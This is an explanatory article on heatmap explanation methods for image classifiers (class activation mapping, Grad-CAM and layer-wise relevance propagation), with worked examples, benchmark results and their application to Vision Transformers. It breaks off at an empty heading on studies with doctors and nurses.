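# CAM, Grad-CAM and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation: From Convolutional Networks to Vision Transformers

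## What does a heatmap explanation claim, and what are the networks it explains?

Class activation mapping (CAM), Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are methods for explaining the output of an image classifier, a neural network that takes a picture and computes a number for each class it can recognise. Given a trained network, an image and a class, each method produces a heatmap, which gives each region of the image a number for its part in the network's output for that class. Researchers published all three methods in 2015 and 2016, when convolutional networks dominated image recognition, and they became standard tools. Vision Transformers, introduced in 2020, lack much of the structure that the methods rely on, but people still use the methods on them. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a similar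 method to these networks.

A heatmap is meant to show which parts of an image led a network to its answer. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, gave their network a picture of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, and it ranked "Pomeranian" first out of 1000 classes. The network ranks classes by a number called the class score, or logit, which it then converts into a probability. A high class score doesn't show whether it came from the dog's face, the fur, the ball or the background. To find out, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of "Pomeranian" at every position. The probability fell sharply when the square covered the face, and the top answer became "tennis ball" when the face was hidden and the ball was visible. Laid over the photograph, the recorded probabilities form a heatmap. *On Pixel-Wise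 Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives the same motive for LRP, saying that a bare yes or no is of limited value to an expert who needs to know where something is or how it is structured.

### Three claims in one picture

A bright patch over a dog's face in a heatmap can mean that the dog is there, that the class score would change if the face changed, or that the face contributed a large part of the score. These are different claims, but the literature doesn't consistently distinguish them.

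Anyone can check where the dog is by looking at the photograph, but its location may have little to do with what the network uses. Zeiler and Fergus also tested a picture of a car, and their classifier reacted most to the wheel. A heatmap that covered the whole car would have matched the object better but described the classifier less accurately. A network can also use the object's surroundings. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) compared how much of an LRP heatmap falls inside and outside the box that people had drawn around the object. Most of it fell inside for "airplane" and "sheep", but the surroundings counted for much more for "chair" and "sofa". If a network recognises sofas partly by the living room, a correct heatmap should highlight the living room too.

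Sensitivity describes how a class score would change if the image were different. Samek and colleagues illustrate it with a photograph of a scooter on a street. The sensitivity map marks stretches of empty road because painting something like a motorbike there would raise the "scooter" score, even though empty road is no evidence of a scooter.

The third claim is about how much of the score the network actually gave belongs to each region of the image, with the shares adding up to the whole score. In LRP, the share assigned to a neuron or pixel is called its relevance, and conservation is the requirement that the relevance in every layer add up to the same total. Relevance is positive when it represents evidence for the class and negative when it represents evidence against it.

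Samek and colleagues make the difference exact with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value $x_p$ by a weight $w_p$ and adds up the results. Sensitivity depends on the weight alone, while a pixel's share of the score is the product $x_p w_p$. Here is a made-up case with three pixels and a score of 1.5:

| Pixel | Value $x_p$ | Weight $w_p$ | Sensitivity $\lvert w_p\rvert$ | Share of the score $x_p w_p$ |
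|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Pixel B has the highest value in the sensitivity column but contributed nothing, because there is nothing at that pixel. Both columns are correct, and a heatmap of either could appear in a paper with the caption "important regions", but neither gives the location of an object.

The division is obvious for a linear classifier but not for a deep network. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that conservation alone does not determine the division. Many divisions add up to the correct total, including a useless one in which every pixel gets the same sign as the total, so the rule for dividing needs some other justification.

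Some of the methods involve more than one of the three claims. LRP is designed to divide the score. CAM also divides it, over a coarse grid of positions, but *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) tests CAM mainly by how well it finds objects. Grad-CAM builds its heatmap from sensitivities, and *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) presents the heatmap both as a way to locate objects and as an account of what the network computed.

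### How people test the claims

Localization is how well a heatmap matches the object's location as marked by people. The usual procedure keeps the part of the heatmap above some threshold (20% of its maximum for Zhou and colleagues, 15% for Selvaraju and colleagues), draws a box around the largest connected piece, and compares that box with one drawn by hand. A simpler test, the pointing game, counts a hit if the heatmap's highest point lands on the object.

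Faithfulness is how well a heatmap matches what the network's output depends on. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion as their reference. They masked patches of the image, measured how the network's score changed, and checked whether Grad-CAM ranked the patches in a similar order. *RISE* (2018) argues that a heatmap's agreement with a box drawn by a human cannot establish what caused the network's decision, and proposes the deletion and insertion tests instead.

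The deletion test removes pixels from the image, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and records the network's output for the class, usually a probability, as pixels are removed. A good ranking makes the output fall fast, so the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order. A good ranking then makes the output rise early, so the area is large. Samek and colleagues use a test similar to deletion but report the area *over* the curve, so a larger value is better.

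*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its first steps stay close to the real photograph, whereas insertion begins at an arbitrary image far from it. Some studies stop the tests after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, according to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023).

Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* that a sharp-looking heatmap can be unfaithful, and that a faithful one can reveal that the network relies on an unintended shortcut.

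### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network receives an image as a grid of numbers, typically 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. Its basic part is the filter, a small block of learned weights. The network slides the filter over the image, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The result is a new grid, with high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. A layer has many filters, and each one produces its own output channel. The grid of activations in one channel for a given image is called a feature map.

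Two operations come between the convolutions. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x)$. Pooling shrinks a feature map, usually by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. In the network of Zeiler and Fergus, the first layer has 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels and yields 96 feature maps of 55 by 55 after pooling. The fifth layer yields 256 maps of 6 by 6 after pooling.

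Channels in deeper layers respond to more complex patterns. Zeiler and Fergus found corners and edges in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in the fifth. The last convolutional layer is a good source for a heatmap because its channels represent something like object parts and its grid still has the layout of the photograph, so the top left of the feature map corresponds to the top left of the image.

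The drawback is low resolution. The final grid is 14 by 14 in VGG-16, which Selvaraju and colleagues use throughout, and 7 by 7 in the original GoogLeNet. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell of the 14 by 14 grid corresponds to a block 16 pixels wide, though its value depends on a wider area. A heatmap from this layer has 196 values, and the smooth blobs in published figures come from enlarging it to the size of the photograph.

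After the last convolution, the network computes class scores from the feature maps. Older designs pass all the values through fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every position and the layout of the image is lost. Others use global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean, and compute each class score as a weighted sum of those means. Either way, the network produces one score $S_c$ per class $c$. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, $P_c = e^{S_c}/\sum_{c'} e^{S_{c'}}$.

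Explanation methods mostly work on a class's score rather than its probability because, as *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) explains, the probability also depends on the scores of other classes. For example, the probability of "Pomeranian" can rise simply because the score for "tennis ball" fell.

The gradient of the score is the last thing needed. It is a list of numbers, one for each input value, that give the rate at which the score changes when that value changes slightly and everything else stays put. Near a given image $I_0$ the network then behaves approximately like the linear classifier in the table above,

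$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0},$$

with the gradient $w$ in the role of the weights. Away from $I_0$ the approximation can be poor, since a deep network is highly non-linear. Backpropagation, the procedure that also drives training, computes the whole gradient in a single pass from the score back to the pixels. It can just as well stop halfway and give the gradient with respect to the feature maps of some layer, which is what Grad-CAM uses.

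### Vision Transformers

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a design for processing text as a sequence of word pieces, to images with as few changes as possible. Its ViT-B/16 model, which makes a good running example, is the "Base" size and uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

An image of 224 by 224 pixels divides into 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 patches. The model flattens each patch into a list of 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels × 3 colours) and multiplies it by a learned matrix. The result is a patch token, a vector that represents the patch inside the network and here also has 768 entries. The model puts one extra token in front, the [CLS] token, which belongs to no patch and starts out the same for every image. It then adds a learned position vector to each of the 197 tokens, because nothing else marks where each patch was in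 the image.

The tokens pass through 12 layers, and every layer has two halves. The first is self-attention, where tokens exchange information. From each token the layer computes a query, a key and a value, three shorter vectors obtained with learned matrices. The product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key measures how well the two match. Softmax turns the matches for token $i$ into positive weights that add up to 1, and the new content for token $i$ is the average of all the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$:

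$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{64}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV.$$

$A$ is the attention matrix, a table of 197 by 197 weights that set how much each token draws on the others. Each layer of ViT-B/16 computes attention 12 times in parallel. Each of these parallel copies, called an attention head, has its own learned matrices and uses queries, keys and values of 64 entries. The layer then joins the heads' outputs and mixes them with one more matrix. Across its 12 layers, the network produces 144 attention matrices for one image, which is one reason the instruction "show the attention" is too vague to follow.

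The second half of the layer is a small two-layer network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes every token separately. Two further devices surround both halves. Layer normalization rescales each token's vector before it enters, by subtracting the mean of its entries, dividing by their spread and applying a learned scale and shift. A residual connection adds what went in to what came out, so that a token keeps its old content alongside the new. Writing $z$ for the tokens, LN for layer normalization and MSA for the multi-head attention just described, one layer computes

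$$z' = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z)) + z, \qquad z'' = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')) + z'.$$

After the twelfth layer, the model normalizes the [CLS] token and computes the class scores from it, using a single linear layer in the fine-tuned model. This step doesn't use the 196 patch tokens directly, so a patch can affect the scores only through information that attention has already carried to [CLS]. A Vision Transformer can instead average the patch tokens and classify the average, much as a convolutional network does with global average pooling. Dosovitskiy and colleagues at first got very poor results this way, then traced the whole difference to the learning rate. With a suitable rate, the two methods work about equally well.

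The 196 patch tokens fit back into a 14 by 14 grid, the same size as the final grid of VGG-16. With 768 channels, this grid has the shape of a stack of convolutional feature maps, but its cells are less closely tied to their locations. In a convolutional network every layer is local, so a cell in the grid depends on its neighbourhood. In a Vision Transformer only the MLP keeps tokens separate, and attention can connect any patch with any other from the first layer on. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image the attention weights reach. Some heads in the lowest layers already drew on most of the image while others stayed close to their own patch. In the upper half of the network most heads drew on distant tokens, so a patch token there holds a good deal of information from outside its patch. Wall and colleagues therefore insist that arranging the tokens in a grid is a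 display step and does not imply that the network represents space that way.

### Earlier tools, and the order of appearance

Heatmaps for neural networks predate all three methods. The sliding grey square, called the occlusion test, is easy to understand but slow, since the network has to process the image again for every position of the square. Zeiler and colleagues had proposed the deconvolutional network in 2011 as a way of learning without labels. In the paper with the grey square, Zeiler and Fergus used it to probe a trained network, running the filters and pooling steps backwards from a chosen activation to a pattern of pixels. A month later Simonyan and colleagues proposed gradient saliency, which computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels and displays its magnitude. They ranked pixels by sensitivity and added that one can expect the sensitive pixels to coincide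 with the object. The scooter picture casts doubt on that inference from sensitivity to location.

Simonyan and colleagues also showed that the deconvolutional network computes the same thing as the gradient except at the ReLU. There, the gradient passes a signal back where the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass, while the deconvolutional network passes it back where the signal is positive. Guided backpropagation, a later variant, imposes both conditions and gives crisper pictures. Selvaraju and colleagues object that neither the deconvolutional network nor guided backpropagation separates the classes. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation produces almost the same picture for "tiger cat" as for "boxer".

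LRP was the first of the three methods to appear, in July 2015. Bach and colleagues designed it for neural networks and for an older family of classifiers. CAM followed in December 2015, for convolutional networks that end in global average pooling. Later papers often date it to 2016, when it was published at a conference. Grad-CAM appeared in October 2016 and removed the requirement that the network end in global average pooling. The Vision Transformer appeared four years after Grad-CAM.

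## How does class activation mapping find where a class is?

CAM depends on global average pooling. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013) introduced this method in *Network In Network* to tie feature maps to classes and to curb overfitting, in which a network fits its training images too closely. They removed the fully connected layers and had the last convolutional layer produce one feature map per class. The mean of each map was the score for its class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, averaging gave an error of 10.41%, compared with 11.59% for a fully connected layer. In the maps they displayed, the strongest activations for the correct class lay roughly on the object, although the network had learned only from class labels. They suggested that object detection could build on this.

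Oquab, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Is object localization for free?*, studied how much a network can learn about where objects are from labels that only name the objects in an image. Their network scored every class at every position of a sliding window and used the highest score for each class as its score for the whole image, which is called global max pooling. They tested it on Pascal VOC 2012, a benchmark of cluttered scenes with 20 object classes, and counted a location as correct if the highest-scoring point fell inside a hand-drawn box or within 18 pixels of it. The network reached a mean average precision of 74.5%, compared with 74.8% for R-CNN, a detector trained on boxes and judged here by the centre of its best box. Always guessing the centre of the image gave 50.9%. The network was much worse at drawing boxes around whole objects. When its boxes had to overlap the true ones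 by half, precision fell to 11.74%, which Oquab and colleagues attributed partly to its focus on distinctive parts such as an aeroplane's propeller.

Zhou and colleagues went back to average pooling, which they didn't claim to have invented. Their contribution was to notice that the weights after the pooling step can be applied before it, while the layout of the image is still preserved.

### From the score to the map

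Suppose the last convolutional layer has feature maps $A_1, A_2, \dots$ on a grid of $H$ by $W$ positions. The score for class $c$ is a weighted sum of the maps' means, where the weight $w_k^c$ sets how much channel $k$ counts for that class. Unlike in *Network In Network*, the channels don't have to match the classes one to one. In one of the networks Zhou and colleagues trained, the channels that counted most for "Lakeland terrier" included one for dog faces and one for fur.

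Leaving out the constant that a linear layer usually adds, the class score is

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \left( \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{x,y} A_k(x,y) \right).$$

This is a sum over channels of sums over positions. Sums can be taken in either order, so the same number is

$$S_c = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y), \qquad M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c A_k(x,y).$$

$M_c$ is the class activation map. It has one value per grid position, and its mean is exactly the class score. Zhou and colleagues pool with a sum instead of a mean, which rescales everything by the constant factor $HW$ but leaves the picture the same.

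Here is a made-up case with two channels on a 2 by 2 grid and weights of 1 and 0.5:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both channels have a mean of 1, so the network computes a score of $1 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.5$. Weighting the maps before averaging gives

$$M = 1 \cdot A_1 + 0.5 \cdot A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

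and the mean of these four values is $6/4 = 1.5$. Dividing each value by four gives the cell's share of the score: 1 for the top left, 0.25 for each of the bottom cells and nothing for the top right.

Another class has different weights, so the same activations give it a different map. With weights of −0.5 and 1, the map is $\begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$ and the score is 0.5, with the top left now counting against the class. Zhou and colleagues show this on a photograph of a domed building, where the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" covers the flat part below.

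Any linear classifier trained on the averages can supply the weights. For new tasks, Zhou and colleagues kept the convolutional layers and trained only a linear classifier on top. The resulting map for "cleaning the floor" highlighted the mop. They trained another classifier on 350 street photographs containing text, with a set of outdoor scenes as negative examples. Its map highlighted the text, even though the classifier was trained without boxes around the words.

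The algebra is exact only on the grid of the last convolutional layer. Overlaying the enlarged map on the image adds the assumption that each cell represents the part of the image beneath it.

### The test on ImageNet

Zhou and colleagues tested CAM on ILSVRC, the yearly ImageNet challenge, with 1000 classes and about 1.3 million training images. They replaced the last layers of AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet with a 1024-channel convolutional layer, global average pooling and a linear layer. They also removed some convolutional or pooling layers to get a finer final grid, 13 by 13 for AlexNet and 14 by 14 for the other two. Then they trained the modified networks further using only class labels.

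They drew a box from the map for each of the five classes the network ranked highest, using the thresholding procedure described earlier. An image counts as an error in the top-5 localization measure unless one of the five guesses has both the right class and a box that overlaps the hand-drawn one well enough. The table gives top-5 errors on the validation images, in percent.

| Network | Classification, original | Classification, modified | Localization with CAM, modified |
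|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11.3 | 13.2 | 43.0 |
| VGGnet | 11.4 | 12.2 | 45.1 |
| AlexNet | 19.5 | 26.3 | 52.2 |
| AlexNet, two extra convolutional layers | 19.5 | 20.9 | 49.5 |

By this measure, classification accuracy fell slightly for GoogLeNet and VGGnet. It fell somewhat more when only the first guess counted, with GoogLeNet's error rising from 31.9% to 35.0%. AlexNet's accuracy fell much more until Zhou and colleagues added two convolutional layers to it.

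Localization error includes classification error, since a box with the wrong class never counts as correct. The modified GoogLeNet's five guesses missed the right class for 13.2% of the images. For another 29.8%, the guesses included the right class but the box was wrong.

On the separate test images, the modified GoogLeNet had an error of 42.9%. The other method that learned without boxes, the gradient saliency of Simonyan and colleagues, had an error of 46.4%. Three networks trained on boxes had lower errors: 34.2% for AlexNet, 29.9% for OverFeat and 26.7% for GoogLeNet.

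Zhou and colleagues report a localization error of 37.1% in their abstract and call it remarkably close to AlexNet's 34.2%. To get that figure, they divided their five guesses among three classes, with a tight and a loose box for each of the two highest-ranked classes and one loose box for the third, because this had helped on the validation images. With one box per class, the gap to AlexNet is almost nine points. The fairer comparison is with the same architecture trained on boxes, and Zhou and colleagues point out that this gap is over ten points even with the extra boxes. CAM still achieved these results without using any boxes in training.

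They also compared average pooling with the max pooling of Oquab and colleagues. If the network in the 2 by 2 example used the maximum of the map as its score, the score would be 4, and raising the bottom cells from 1 to 2 would not change it. With averaging, every cell that responds adds to the score, so training encourages the network to respond to more of the object. The experiment supports this, though the difference is modest. GoogLeNet had a localization error of 43.0% with average pooling and 45.3% with max pooling.

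### What CAM requires, and what it misses

The two sums can be swapped only if the network computes the score by averaging the feature maps and applying a linear layer. VGG-16 and AlexNet instead have fully connected layers with ReLUs between them, so using CAM requires replacing those layers and retraining. The heatmap then explains the new network, which has different weights and makes somewhat different mistakes. Grad-CAM avoids retraining by taking its weights from gradients. A Vision Transformer that averages its patch tokens before a linear layer already has the structure CAM needs.

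The original GoogLeNet also has global average pooling, so CAM works on it without retraining, but the map is only 7 by 7. Its localization error was 49.3%, over six percentage points higher than the modified version's, although it classified images more accurately. Zhou and colleagues attribute the higher localization error to the coarse grid.

The most persistent problem is that the map tends to mark only the most distinctive part of an object. In Zhou and colleagues' examples, it marks the heads of a hen and a briard (a breed of dog). A map of $\begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ has the same mean as the one in the worked example, so both give the class a score of 1.5, and training uses only the score. If the head is enough to distinguish a hen from 999 other classes, training doesn't force the network to respond to the body as well.

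Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, argue that locating an object from class labels alone can be impossible in principle. They treat CAM as a patch classifier that learns only from the average over each image, and suppose it has learned perfectly, so that it gives every patch the true probability that an image containing such a patch belongs to the class. A threshold on this map can separate the object from the background only if every object patch has at least as high a probability as every background patch. Photographs of ducks often break this condition because they show a lot of water and few feet. If 90% of water patches come from duck pictures but only 80% of patches with webbed feet do, any threshold low enough to keep the feet also keeps the water. Reading the map in a different way would not fix this, but adding photographs of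 lakes without ducks would help, because they make water weaker evidence of a duck.

Much of the research after CAM aimed to make the map cover the whole object. Hide-and-Seek blanks out random patches of the training images so that the network can't rely on one part, and ACoL erases the highest-scoring region and trains a second branch on the rest. Papers reported steady gains, with the share of images given both the right class and a good box rising from 43.6% for CAM to 48.7% for the best of its successors on ImageNet, and from 49.4% to 62.3% on a set of bird photographs.

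Choe and colleagues doubted that the maps had improved much. The newer methods have more settings, and researchers had chosen these using boxes, sometimes those of the test images. The threshold also matters a great deal. In the worked example, a threshold of 20% of the maximum keeps three of the four cells, so the box covers the whole grid, while 30% keeps only the top left cell. Choe and colleagues therefore tuned each method on the same small set of images with marked objects, ran 30 trials of settings for each, and scored each at its own best threshold.

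CAM scored 64.5 at finding objects, averaged over three datasets and three networks. Five later methods that build on it scored between 0.5 and 3.7 points lower. A blob in the centre of every image, with no learning, scored 50.5. A simple network trained on the tuning images, between 5 and 25 per class, scored 72.3. So even with only a handful of marked objects per class, training a network on them works better than using them to tune a heatmap. These scores don't measure how well any of the maps describes the classifier.

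### Seeds for segmentation

Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, and marking pixels by hand takes several minutes per image. CAM can provide rough labels without this manual work. In *Seed, Expand and Constrain*, Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016) used only the locations above 20% of each map's maximum, called seeds, as labels. For the background, they used the 10% of locations with the lowest values in a gradient saliency map. They then trained a segmentation network to match the seeds, expand them to a plausible size and follow the edges in the image.

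The usual measure is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For each class, it divides the number of pixels in both the predicted and hand-marked regions by the number in either, then averages over the classes. On the Pascal VOC 2012 test images, Kolesnikov and Lampert reached 51.7%, 13.5 points above the best earlier method trained on the same kind of labels. The same segmentation network trained on hand-marked pixels reached 70.3%, though they caution against a direct comparison. Their network confused boats with water and trains with tracks, failures that look like the duck problem.

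According to *A Survey on Label-efficient Deep Image Segmentation* (2022), every segmentation method that learned from image labels started from CAM seeds, and much of the work went into repairing seeds that missed part of the object or extended onto another class.

Newer methods use large pretrained models for part of the job. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines objects precisely but doesn't name them, and CLIP, trained on images with captions, can match regions to words. *Emerging Trends in Pseudo-Label Refinement for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey, describes the common way of using SAM, which is to give each outline the class of the rough label that overlaps it most. It also finds that research is moving towards CLIP and that a substantial gap to full supervision remains. *ModuSeg* (2026) separates finding objects from naming them and reports 86.6% on the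 VOC test images, 7 points above the best earlier method, and 56.7% on COCO, a larger benchmark with 80 classes. Little of the rise from 51.7% can be credited to better heatmaps, because the newer systems start from far stronger pretrained models. SAM was trained on a huge collection of object masks, so a method that uses it no longer relies on image labels alone.

CAM is still used, particularly for rough localization. *Mutually Exclusive Multiclass Lesion Segmentation in Neuroimaging* (2026) describes CAM and its variants as the most widely used mechanism for localization from weak labels, and lists partial coverage and coarse resolution among their faults.

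## How does Grad-CAM do the same for other convolutional networks, and what does it lose?

CAM takes its channel weights from the linear layer that follows global average pooling. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers instead, so no single weight connects a channel to a class. Grad-CAM, introduced by Selvaraju and colleagues, weights each channel by a gradient, averaged over the grid, that measures how fast the class score would rise if the channel's activations rose slightly. Backpropagation can compute this gradient for any network whose output is a differentiable function of its feature maps.

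### The procedure

Grad-CAM takes five steps:

1. Choose a target score $S_c$, normally the class score before the softmax, and a convolutional layer, normally the last one.
2. Run the image through the network and keep the layer's feature maps $A_k$, each with $Z$ positions.
3. Backpropagate from $S_c$ to that layer and average the gradient over each feature map. The average is the channel's weight, $\alpha_k^c$.
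4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add up the results, and set negative values to zero with a ReLU.
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image by interpolation, and rescale it for display.

In symbols, the third and fourth steps are

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(x,y)}, \qquad L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_k\Big).$$

This costs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, far less than the occlusion test.

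Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps get steadily worse when computed from earlier layers, whose channels respond to smaller and simpler patterns. In a 200-layer ResNet, a convolutional network with residual connections, the maps located a cat and a dog correctly throughout the last group of layers but failed in earlier groups, where the grid has a different resolution. A Vision Transformer has no final convolutional layer from which to compute the map.

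Some implementations of Grad-CAM differ from the published method. In *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2022) report that some start from the probability after the softmax and others discard negative gradients before averaging. Two papers that report "Grad-CAM" heatmaps may therefore have used different formulas.

### Why it agrees with CAM

Suppose the network does end in global average pooling and a linear layer, so that its class score is the sum of the maps' means weighted by $w_k^c$. Raising one activation $A_k(x,y)$ by a small amount raises the mean of its map by $1/Z$ of that amount, and the score by $w_k^c/Z$ of it. The gradient is therefore $w_k^c/Z$ at every position. Averaging identical numbers changes nothing, so $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c/Z$ and

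$$\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c A_k = \frac{1}{Z} M_c,$$

where $M_c$ is the class activation map. The factor $1/Z$ disappears when the map is rescaled for display.

In the 2 by 2 example from the previous section, the weights were 1 and 0.5 and $Z$ is 4. Grad-CAM's weights are thus 0.25 and 0.125, and its map is

$$0.25\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 0.125\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

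These are the same shares of the score that CAM gave, and they add up to 1.5. The experimental results match the algebra. On the original GoogLeNet, which has the structure CAM requires, Selvaraju and colleagues report the same localization errors for CAM and Grad-CAM.

With several fully connected layers, the gradient usually differs between positions. It also changes from image to image, because each image activates a different set of ReLUs. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ then describes the network only for inputs close to one image, and the map's values may no longer add up to the score.

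### The ReLU and the negative weights

The final ReLU is there because Selvaraju and colleagues want to show only evidence for the class. They argue that negative positions probably belong to other classes in the picture. The second class in the 2 by 2 example had weights of −0.5 and 1, which gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

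The ReLU removes the top-left value, which counted against the class. The remaining values add up to 1, but the score is 0.5, so a Grad-CAM map doesn't divide the score among locations, even when the values before the ReLU add up to it exactly.

The ReLU helps Grad-CAM locate objects much better. When Selvaraju and colleagues removed it, the share of ImageNet images for which the first guess had the wrong class or a bad box rose from 59.7% to 75.0%. Other choices mattered less. Taking the maximum of the gradients instead of the mean gave 60.0%, and using their absolute values gave 58.2%, slightly better than the published method. This last result slightly weakens the case for Grad-CAM as an explanation, since absolute values discard the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it.

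Reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging shows the evidence against a class. In the example, this yields a map with 0.5 in the top left and zero elsewhere. Erasing the activation there would raise the score from 0.5 to 1. Selvaraju and colleagues call such maps counterfactual explanations, and show that for a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map of evidence against "cat" marks the dog.

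The weights are informative even without a map. Selvaraju and colleagues used an existing method to name channels after the things they respond to. For a photograph of a bookstore, the channels with the highest weights responded to books and shelves, and those with the lowest responded to sky, road, water and cars.

### Guided Grad-CAM

A 14 by 14 map can show that a cat matters but not why the network predicted "tiger cat". Selvaraju and colleagues therefore multiply the enlarged Grad-CAM map pixel by pixel with the guided backpropagation image. The product, Guided Grad-CAM, shows the stripes, ears and eyes of the cat and leaves out the dog.

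In Guided Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM selects the region and guided backpropagation fills in the detail. Guided backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for every class, so visible stripes are weak evidence that the network used them for the class "tiger cat". *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) cites earlier work in which guided backpropagation partly reconstructed the image. It also cites work in which Guided Grad-CAM failed a test that plain Grad-CAM passed, because its pictures remained convincing after the network's weights had been randomized.

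### The original experiments

Selvaraju and colleagues tested localization on ImageNet using unmodified trained networks. The table gives their validation errors for VGG-16, in percent, but CAM's figures are for the modified network. The c-MWP method models attention as a probabilistic competition between neurons.

| Method | Classification, first guess | Localization, first guess | Localization, five guesses |
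|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 30.4 | 56.5 | 46.4 |
| CAM | 33.4 | 57.2 | 45.1 |
| Gradient saliency | 30.4 | 61.1 | 51.5 |
| c-MWP | 30.4 | 70.9 | 63.0 |

Grad-CAM has a slightly lower first-guess localization error than CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues count in its favour, but the difference comes from better classification. Subtracting the classification error from the localization error gives the share of images with the right class but a bad box, which is 26.1% for Grad-CAM and 23.8% for CAM. CAM's boxes were a little better, and it also did better with five guesses. Grad-CAM is useful in practice because it gets close to CAM without retraining the network or making it less accurate.

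In a version of the pointing game that also gave credit for rejecting classes absent from the image, Grad-CAM scored 70.6% and c-MWP 60.3%. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as seeds for Kolesnikov and Lampert's segmentation method and reported 49.6% mIoU on Pascal VOC 2012, compared with 44.6% for CAM seeds. Kolesnikov and Lampert had reported 51.7% with CAM seeds on the test images, so the two set-ups evidently differ, and the five-point gain may not carry over.

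The faithfulness test measured the rank correlation between the heatmaps and occlusion maps on 2510 images. A correlation of 1 means that both put the patches in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Grad-CAM reached 0.254, compared with 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Even 0.254 is a weak correlation, so the Grad-CAM heatmap is a poor substitute for the occlusion test when the exact order of the patches matters.

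#### Studies with people

In the first study, Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 crowd workers visualizations of photographs that each contained two kinds of object, but not the photographs themselves. Each visualization was for one of the two classes, and the workers had to say which. The study covered 90 pairs of image and class and four methods, with nine ratings per visualization. Workers chose correctly 61.2% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.4% with guided backpropagation alone. Adding Grad-CAM to the deconvolutional network raised the figure from 53.3% to 60.4%. Guessing would give about 50%. Grad-CAM clearly adds information about the class, but workers still chose wrongly almost 40% of the time.

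The second study tested whether visualizations help people recognise the better of two networks. VGG-16 classifies Pascal images more accurately than AlexNet, with a mean average precision of 79.1% against 69.2%. The 54 workers saw a visualization from each network for the same image, which both networks had classified correctly. They rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2, where a positive score favoured VGG-16. The average was 1.27 for Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 for guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that the visualizations help people place trust in the network that generalizes better. However, guided backpropagation alone produced most of the effect, and with just two networks the study can't rule out that VGG-16 simply produces better-looking pictures.

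#### Doctors and nurses

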